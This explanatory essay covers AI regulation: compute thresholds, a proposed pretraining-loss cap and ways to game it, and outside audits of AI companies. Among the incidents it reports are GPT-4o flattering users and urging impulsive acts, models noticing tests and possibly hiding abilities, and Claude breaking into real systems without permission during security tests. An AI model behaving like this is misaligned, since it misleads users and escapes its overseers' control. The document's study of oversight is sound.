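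California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If Anthropic has done so even once, it has to publish and follow a safety framework. But it has to issue release reports and incident reports only for models that are themselves above the threshold. The table applies these rules to a hypothetical model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations by a company with revenue above $500 million.

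| Duty | Company has another model above 10²⁶ | Company has no model above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| California: publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| California: publish a report when releasing this model | No | No |
| California: report a critical incident involving this model | No | No |
| EU: evaluate this model and reduce systemic risks | Yes | Yes |

The answers would be the same even if this model were the most capable in the world. For now the gap in California has limited practical effect because Anthropic usually publishes safety reports for its models anyway, but a company that prefers secrecy could stop publishing them.

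Europe's threshold is harder to escape because a model has to use less than a tenth of the compute in California's threshold to fall below it, and the Commission can still designate a smaller model that is equally capable. Anthropic has been asking American legislators to lower their threshold to 10²⁵ since June 2026, 机器之心 reports, so the disclosure also supports the company's proposal. The change would place more duties on Anthropic, but its smaller competitors would probably find those duties harder to afford.

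### Too many models above the threshold

A fixed number can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They assumed that total compute for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would use 30 to 40% of it to train models for release. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023.

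| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Fewer models than forecast could come under a law, because some developers won't sell in Europe and the AI Act may not cover every image or video generator. The number could also be higher, because companies that modify a model may have duties too. Kaplan's disclosure is another reason to think the forecast is too high. The forecast's historical data include outside estimates of training compute, and its method assumes that leading developers will keep enlarging their training runs. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 also depends on estimates that companies rarely confirm.

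Whether 165 models would be too many depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a model with that ability is just as dangerous when a hundred others have it too. In that case, the regulator needs more staff, and raising the threshold would be a mistake. If the danger comes mainly from abilities that nobody has learned to defend against, most of the 165 will be less of a concern by 2028, because people will already know how to defend against what they can do. Hacking may be closer to this second case, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

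### Chips that Nvidia designed to a limit

US limits on chip exports show how a company may respond when its sales depend on a number. In October 2022 the government began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that reached both of two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, scored 4,992. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters when thousands of chips work on one model.

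Nvidia designed the A800 and later the H800 for Chinese customers. It left their processing almost unchanged and slowed their connections.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

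DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to make up for the slow connections between them. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek therefore trained one of the most capable open models of its time on chips just under the export limit, using about a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold.

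In October 2023 the government dropped the connection speed limit and relied on the processing score, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area. One of these lower limits was 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. The new rule restricted training, because the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's processing power. But the H20 has faster memory than the H100, and memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model. The rule set no limit on memory speed, just as developers were starting to gain more from using extra compute to run models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and three months later it said it would grant one. Officials were therefore using their discretion to decide whether the chip could be sold, which the formula was supposed to settle.

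Nvidia could give up whichever feature its customers would miss least. An AI developer near a training threshold has similar options, such as distilling a larger model or letting a smaller one reason for longer. But there is no public evidence that any developer has kept a training run below 10²⁶ operations to avoid a law. Anthropic attributes its smaller runs to efficiency, and the duties in SB 53 are probably too light to justify redesigning a model. A law that blocked or delayed releases above the threshold would give companies a much stronger reason to stay below it.

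### Changing the number

The simplest remedy is to let an agency update the threshold, as the EU does. An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025). They also removed a requirement for independent audits and excluded every model below the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year from 2027, but they will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

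That takes time. Moses notes that a new Californian law usually takes effect the following January, and that a bill can take effect sooner only through a two-thirds vote or some other special route. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, every fifteen months of delay leaves the threshold too high by another factor of about ten.

An agency could change the threshold faster, but it would still have to decide whether to lower or raise it. To keep covering the same capability, it would have to cut the threshold from 10²⁶ to 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations within two years, which would leave it with far more models to review. To keep the number of reviews steady, it would have to raise the threshold and stop covering capabilities that had worried it before. Heim and Koessler discuss a partial solution called effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its algorithms. A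 training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations using methods three times as efficient as those of a reference year would count as 1.5 × 10²⁶. However, only the developer has the information to calculate the efficiency multiplier, and it would have a strong incentive to choose a low one.

### Thresholds that move with the largest model

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. It would cover about 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028 (with a range of 6 to 35). A small agency could plan for that. Hooker's version would cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year.

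Relative thresholds keep the workload steady by dropping older models. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run, and that run grew from 5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶. A new model trained with 10²⁶ operations would no longer be covered, even if it were more capable than any model the rule had covered a year earlier. One wasteful training run by a competitor would be enough to cause this. Developers also can't be sure of their duties in advance if the size of the largest run is secret. A percentage rule also requires somebody to decide what counts as a separate model. A rule for the top 5% covers ten models out of 200, but twenty if companies release another 200 trivial ones.

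Both versions suit a regulator that wants to watch the leading developers. They work badly for a danger that stays the same size while the frontier advances, and they undercount efficient models even more.

### Regulating the company

Legislators could instead regulate companies by their size or spending. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), partly because much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, including how it guards its models and uses them before release. A company that spends billions on AI research can't escape such a rule by training more efficiently, and auditors already check its accounts.

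Most American measures add a test of company size to the compute threshold rather than replacing the threshold. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, SB 53's revenue test was meant to spare smaller start-ups. Legislators then raised it from $100 million to $500 million. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold of 10²⁶. These size tests reduce inclusion errors, but they don't help cover a highly capable model below the compute threshold.

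A Michigan bill uses spending thresholds instead of compute. It covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. DeepSeek put the rental cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, so V3 only just meets even the low $5 million threshold.

Revenue is a worse measure than spending for this purpose. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. Under SB 53, it could train a model of any size and still have only the lighter duties. A spending threshold would cover it, but might also cover companies that spend heavily on harmless products, such as film recommendation software, unless officials define which spending counts. Neither measure would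 cover a small group that adapts a powerful model someone else has released.

California may go further. In November the state government recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). A new bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest companies can use for AI that improves itself. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News) reports that the bill applies to the five fastest-moving companies and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. Quarterly changes could keep up with efficiency gains far better than a limit fixed in statute. But the office would know which companies each change helped, and someone would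 have to decide which five were moving fastest.

A more modest change would be to join the existing tests with "or", so that a developer is covered if it exceeds either a compute threshold or a threshold for AI spending. This would cover both a company that spends little overall but trains one very large model and an efficient company that spends heavily but keeps every model below 10²⁶. More companies would have to file reports, but that burden is fairly small as long as the duties are mostly about disclosure.

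## Does a measure still work once it is a limit? The proposal to cap pretraining loss

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, whereas pretraining loss measures part of the result. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with a sixth of the compute, the model's loss stays the same. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should agree on loss-based limits for their most capable models. The proposal is part of a wider debate about pacing, which means slowing the development of such models by agreement or by law.

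### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki thinks most techniques for building AI draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict an enormous amount of text. Prediction can require a lot of understanding. For example, a model can better predict the last line of a worked sum if it can do the sum. On this view, surprising new abilities appear mainly as models get better at prediction, so a measure of prediction could serve as a shared benchmark of general intelligence, even if AI systems end up doing most of the development work.

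He supported the argument with figures that companies usually keep secret. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, on internal code it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts the losses at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects that, by then, the main methods of checking a model's behaviour will work less well and models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

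Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, and would then agree on the next one. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He meant loss to be one of several measures, and he listed weaknesses himself. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises them: companies are hard to compare, loss is far removed from any practical test of danger, progress also happens outside pretraining, and no one knows at what point loss will stop falling.

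The limit would be a number, but the condition for exceeding it is closer to a standard, because somebody has to decide whether a new monitoring method is good enough. Pachocki doesn't name anyone to do this. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote eight days later that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. They didn't name an outside body to verify such pauses either.

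### What the number means

A language model reads text as tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. Take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results:

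L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to token tᵢ given the tokens before it. L is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power L.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the correct next three tokens of a sentence. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the loss. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

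| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model with new results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Start of Pachocki's window | 0.70 | 2.01 | 50% |
| End of Pachocki's window | 0.68 | 1.97 | 51% |

The last column is a geometric average calculated from the loss. The small differences compound across tokens. Over a 100-token passage, a model with a loss of 0.70 assigns the correct text about 400 times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.76 does.

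Loss can't fall to zero because some real text is unpredictable, such as a randomly chosen password. Nobody knows how much, and this affects how to interpret Pachocki's window. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test is 0.65, then going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than half of the error that a better model could avoid. If the lowest possible loss is 0.40, the same step removes only a sixth of that error.

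A lower loss also does not always go with more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that when a new model is more confident than an old one, it has the lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. In an invented example, two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first is right eight times and always 60% confident, so its average loss is 0.59. The second is right nine times but always 99.9% confident, and its one mistake raises its average loss to 0.69. Raschka likewise points out that the measure reflects prediction and not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it still tracks models' apparent performance.

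### Comparing one company with another

Companies split text into tokens differently, which makes the average loss per token misleading. David Manheim, a researcher who has written about Goodhart's law, raised this problem on the day of the proposal. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's models would therefore have a lower loss per token and seem closer to any fixed limit.

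Suppose two companies' models predict the same 400-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. One company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125.

| | Coarser tokens | Finer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 100 | 100 |
| Number of tokens | 100 | 125 |
| Loss per token | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Number of characters | 400 | 400 |
| Loss per character | 0.25 | 0.25 |

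With a limit of 0.90 per token, the second company would have to stop and the first could carry on, although their models are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference, because both models predict the same characters. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied to critics that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Manheim's remaining complaint was that it is unfair to make a rule-maker's rivals explain why the rule needs adjusting, even when the rule-maker acts in good faith.

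The same problem may affect OpenAI's figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the company's chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Differences in the test material are harder to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so Kaplan compared how fast the two companies' losses had fallen rather than their levels. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create one test for everyone. But a model also scores better on text that resembles its training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) varies the training data, so it compares models on ten sets of test questions instead of by loss. In its small experiments, better data between 2019 and 2025 made training about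 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. If most progress comes from data, a measure that is sensitive to the choice of data should be used with care.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a related criticism of OpenAI's chart. Recent models train on more code, so they could have improved more at predicting code than at other things. Vladimir Ivanov, of the research group Aether, found little sign of this in models that anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, he measured loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, all published after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others.

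Companies could also cheat on a public test. The usual method is to train on the answers, which lowers the loss, but under a cap companies would want a higher one. A company that knew which programs were in the test could raise its loss by leaving similar programs out of its training data. The body running the test would therefore have to keep the programs secret and replace them regularly.

### A sudden fall in loss

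The evaluation group METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's newest internal model from the calculation, and they discuss what further data would help explain the change.

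Caution is warranted because there are only thirteen models, and only some of them came after February. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, and Ord suspected that the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured loss. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase described this as doubtful but possible.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor gw (2026) offered a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years. In spring 2026 it finished a model that Brockman described as combining two years of research. If OpenAI was catching up, the sharp fall reflects a backlog of improvements applied all at once, and the rate should slow again. gw didn't claim to know this was true but thought METR should have included the explanation.

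The explanation affects how soon a cap would make any difference. The table shows how long loss would take to fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window. The middle row uses the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 over roughly four years, a reasonable guess at the long-run rate if the catch-up explanation is right.

| Rate of fall | Per year | Years to reach 0.70 | Years to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
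| Whole period | about 0.06 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Even at the middle rate, companies would have only about a year to agree on the rules and find something better than today's monitors.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in the same article that disclosed how little compute most Claude models had used. He called OpenAI's data a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He described loss as an excellent research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to basing a limit on it.

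His main evidence is that models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Anthropic combines many test results into an internal index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports these scores for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

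*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller gap, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with almost the same loss. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to let loss fall below 0.90, they could still have built o3, the most capable model in the table, but not the weaker GPT-4.5. The cap would have restricted OpenAI very little for most of the next three years, because the loss of its models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

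Kaplan also objects that companies can change the loss they report. The loss depends on how a company arranges its training and on the format of the test. Two honest companies could therefore report different figures for similar models, and a dishonest one could choose from a wide range of figures.

Kaplan's most serious worry is that a cap would change what companies work on. If they can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning teaches a model to do whatever earns a high score, which may include behaviour that nobody intended. A cap could therefore slow progress but make the models companies build harder to trust.

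Kaplan would combine several measures: a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested publishing how much research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less about the principle than about how much weight to give loss. In the studies of bank failure, too, a few measures together worked better than one. But these alternatives are harder to define than loss. Two auditors given the same model and text should calculate the same loss, but they could easily disagree about how much of a research project an AI system did.

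### How much a cap would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. He took 19 downloadable models that reason before they answer, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and compared their scores on Epoch AI's capability index with the loss of the pretrained models behind them. He corrected the losses for differences in tokens and fitted an equation of this form:

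score = a − b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly rise in scores among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress (35 to 75%) would have happened even if loss had stayed the same. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the pattern also holds for the leading companies' private models.

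He isn't sure that pretraining loss would still work as a measure once it is capped. His models come from a period when companies were free to improve both stages of training. Under a cap, they would move people and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up. But reinforcement learning could run out of easy gains if the pretrained models stopped improving. Ivanov points out that halving the rate is still better than doing nothing, and might be the right amount.

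### Gameable, incomplete and perhaps still worth having

Larsen, Lifland and Westover work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree not to train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They concluded that it would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down.

They are sure that a company could cheat. Their example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite. The model could be extremely capable and still be well within the limit. Anyone would notice that trick, but a company might find subtler ones, such as making a model overconfident, like the one above that was right nine times out of ten and still had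 the higher loss. An auditor could reverse a crude version of this by adjusting the model's probabilities and measuring again. Lowering that model's confidence from 99.9% to 90% would bring its loss down to 0.33.

Larsen and colleagues would let auditors read the training code, inspect the data and train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They also describe cases where it would be hard to tell whether a company was cheating. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and the usual measure of loss might then understate what the model can do.

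Their other main concern is that researchers would keep finding better methods while the cap stopped companies from using them. If training methods continued to become six times more efficient each year, the recent estimate by Ho and colleagues, then after a two-year cap a company could get the equivalent of 36 times as much compute from the chips it already had. If the cap then ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump within a single training run. Someone who had not agreed to any limit could also steal the methods during the two years and use them immediately.

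Larsen and colleagues call this accumulated progress an overhang. They don't think it defeats the proposal, because almost every way of slowing AI creates one. If companies move chips from research to other work, for instance, they can move them back later. The limit would do more harm than good only if the faster progress afterwards outweighed the time gained, and companies could lift it gradually. Pachocki's version doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so companies can use improvements in it at once. This weakens the cap, but it also creates less of an overhang than a cap on all capabilities would. Larsen and colleagues would still prefer to limit research into better pretraining methods as well.

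They agree with Kaplan that loss misses too much. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build still more capable systems despite the cap. But they see this as a reason to add further limits later, whereas Kaplan worries that a partial cap could do harm if it pushed companies towards a more dangerous kind of training. The disagreement depends on whether the extra reinforcement learning under a cap would be riskier than the pretraining it replaced, and neither side has measured that.

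### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, name the four failures in their taxonomy, which call for different remedies:

- **Regressional:** The measure is an imperfect guide from the outset, so the highest scores partly reflect noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a team drafts basketball players by height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest is not necessarily the best.
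- **Extremal:** The measure tracks the goal over the range people have observed but not beyond it. Above the speed it was designed for, a wind gauge may give readings that are too low, so its readings no longer predict the damage.
- **Causal:** The rule-maker's own action changes the relationship. Someone may choose a site for windmills by measuring the wind, but enough windmills will slow the wind down.
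- **Adversarial:** Other people respond in pursuit of their own goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Manheim and Garrabrant mostly describe people who try to raise a score. A cap on loss works differently, but a similar argument applies. Suppose a model's capability is

G = f(L) + R,

where f(L) is the part that its loss predicts and R is everything else, including reinforcement learning. The cap requires L to stay at or above some level c. A company that wants the most capable model it may legally build will take L down to c and then make R as large as it can. The cap thus gives companies a reason to increase exactly the part of capability that it doesn't measure.

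| Form | Objection to a cap on loss | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Loss ranks GPT-4.5 above the more capable o3 | Add measures of the finished model |
| Extremal | Nobody knows which abilities will appear below 0.70, or where loss will stop falling | Set limits close together and test models at each one |
| Causal | With loss held fixed, progress comes from reinforcement learning, so the same loss goes with more capability each year | Re-estimate the relationship every few months |
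| Adversarial | Companies raise the loss without weakening the model | Let auditors inspect the code and data and retrain the model |

The categories overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge. The move towards reinforcement learning is causal because the cap causes it, and adversarial because companies choose it for their own reasons, even if they report every figure honestly. Pachocki's plan for a series of limits already includes something like the remedy in the second row. The remedies in the other rows require people with access to the companies, and the proposal includes little detail about who they would be.

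Loss has a good record as a measure of progress. Developers have tried to lower it for years, and it still tracks ability, while many other tests have become useless. But that record comes from a period when everyone wanted a low loss. Under a cap, companies would benefit from a high one, and nobody has seen how well loss tracks ability under that incentive. Making a model predict worse on one particular test is much easier than making it predict better. Manheim, replying to a critic of the proposal, agreed that a company could easily sabotage its score on a given test, but still thought pretraining loss was harder to game than most plausible alternatives. He also thought that a limit on pretraining alone would be fundamentally insufficient.

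### The GPT-4o update

A measure can also mislead a company that isn't trying to game it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

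OpenAI trained its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These were a sensible proxy for quality, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

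In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is mainly a regressional failure. A user's approval reflects partly how useful an answer is and partly how pleasant it is to read, so training for approval increased both, without anyone needing to cheat. The failure also illustrates why Kaplan is wary of moving effort into reinforcement learning, where a flawed score directly shapes a model's behavior.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem, partly because they relied on similar evidence. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the model, as one would expect if it had learned to please them. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose its figures over their impressions and released the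 update. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to let such impressions block future releases, even when the figures look good.

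## Does expert judgement do better? Audits and evaluations of AI companies

The testers who felt that something was off with GPT-4o were a better guide than OpenAI's figures. Critics of simple rules need more evidence than this one case, because impressions can also be wrong and outside experts usually depend on the company for information. There is now a small public record of outsiders judging an AI company's safety, most of it from METR's reviews of Anthropic.

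In a regime based on judgement, the company argues that its models are safe enough, and an outside body assesses the argument. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power call such an argument a safety case.

Anthropic published an early version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

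By August 2026 the argument had grown to 186 pages. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, which means models pursuing goals that people didn't intend. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the claim about undetected misalignment with evidence from earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, details of how it trained the current models, and direct tests. It also published Claude's assessment of the argument.

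In a much simplified form, the reviewers have to estimate

risk = c × m × f,

where c is the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, m is the chance that a capable model would try, and f is the chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Nobody can measure any of these as directly as a count of operations.

### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to its models' limited capabilities and less to its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

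The reason for the verdict matters more than the verdict. In an invented example, an optimistic reviewer estimates m at 1% and f at 10%, while a pessimistic one estimates them at 20% and 50%.

| | Risk if c is 2% | Risk if c is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic reviewer | 0.002% | 0.08% |
| Pessimistic reviewer | 0.2% | 8% |

With weak models, both reviewers might call the risk low even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. The same disagreement about strong models could decide whether a company should stop. METR's agreement with Anthropic in an easy case is therefore little evidence that experts would agree in a hard one.

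Still, the review provides information that a threshold never could. Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's conclusion separately from its reasons, and their explanation implies that the reassurance will no longer hold as models improve. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They published all this although Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

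METR had been critical before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, raised concerns about the strength of its reasoning and the possibility that models notice when they are being tested.

METR's reassurance, however, depends on capabilities it can't fully test. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the August report, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for METR to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. The October reviewers, who described their work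 as "relatively lightweight", had even less evidence because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

Outside review can also help by making a company look harder at its own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases where Claude reached the internet without permission, and found three incidents in which it broke into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR then came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

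### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have since given evaluators much more access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help competitors or criminals, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

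Readers have to take a lot on trust under this arrangement, as METR's first results under closer access show. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is where a second opinion would help.

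OpenAI's version is narrower. Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot that followed as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment.

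Each of the four assessors has a defined job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), METR will look for unusual behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Goodfire will analyse signals inside the models during training.

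Assessors who handle sensitive material must work in OpenAI's offices on its devices. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. A committee of OpenAI's board sees the full reports, so the directors can notice if managers redact too much. Apollo also insisted on the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison works for access, but bank examiners have powers that no AI company has offered evaluators.

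| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company | Federal law |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Set for each project | All the bank's records |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays | Findings are mostly secret |
| Power to halt anything | None announced | None announced | Their agency can order a bank to stop |

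Examiners can question a bank's officers under oath, and obstructing them is a federal crime. Their agencies can also fine a bank or remove its executives. When METR finds a serious problem, it can tell the company and, subject to redactions, the public.

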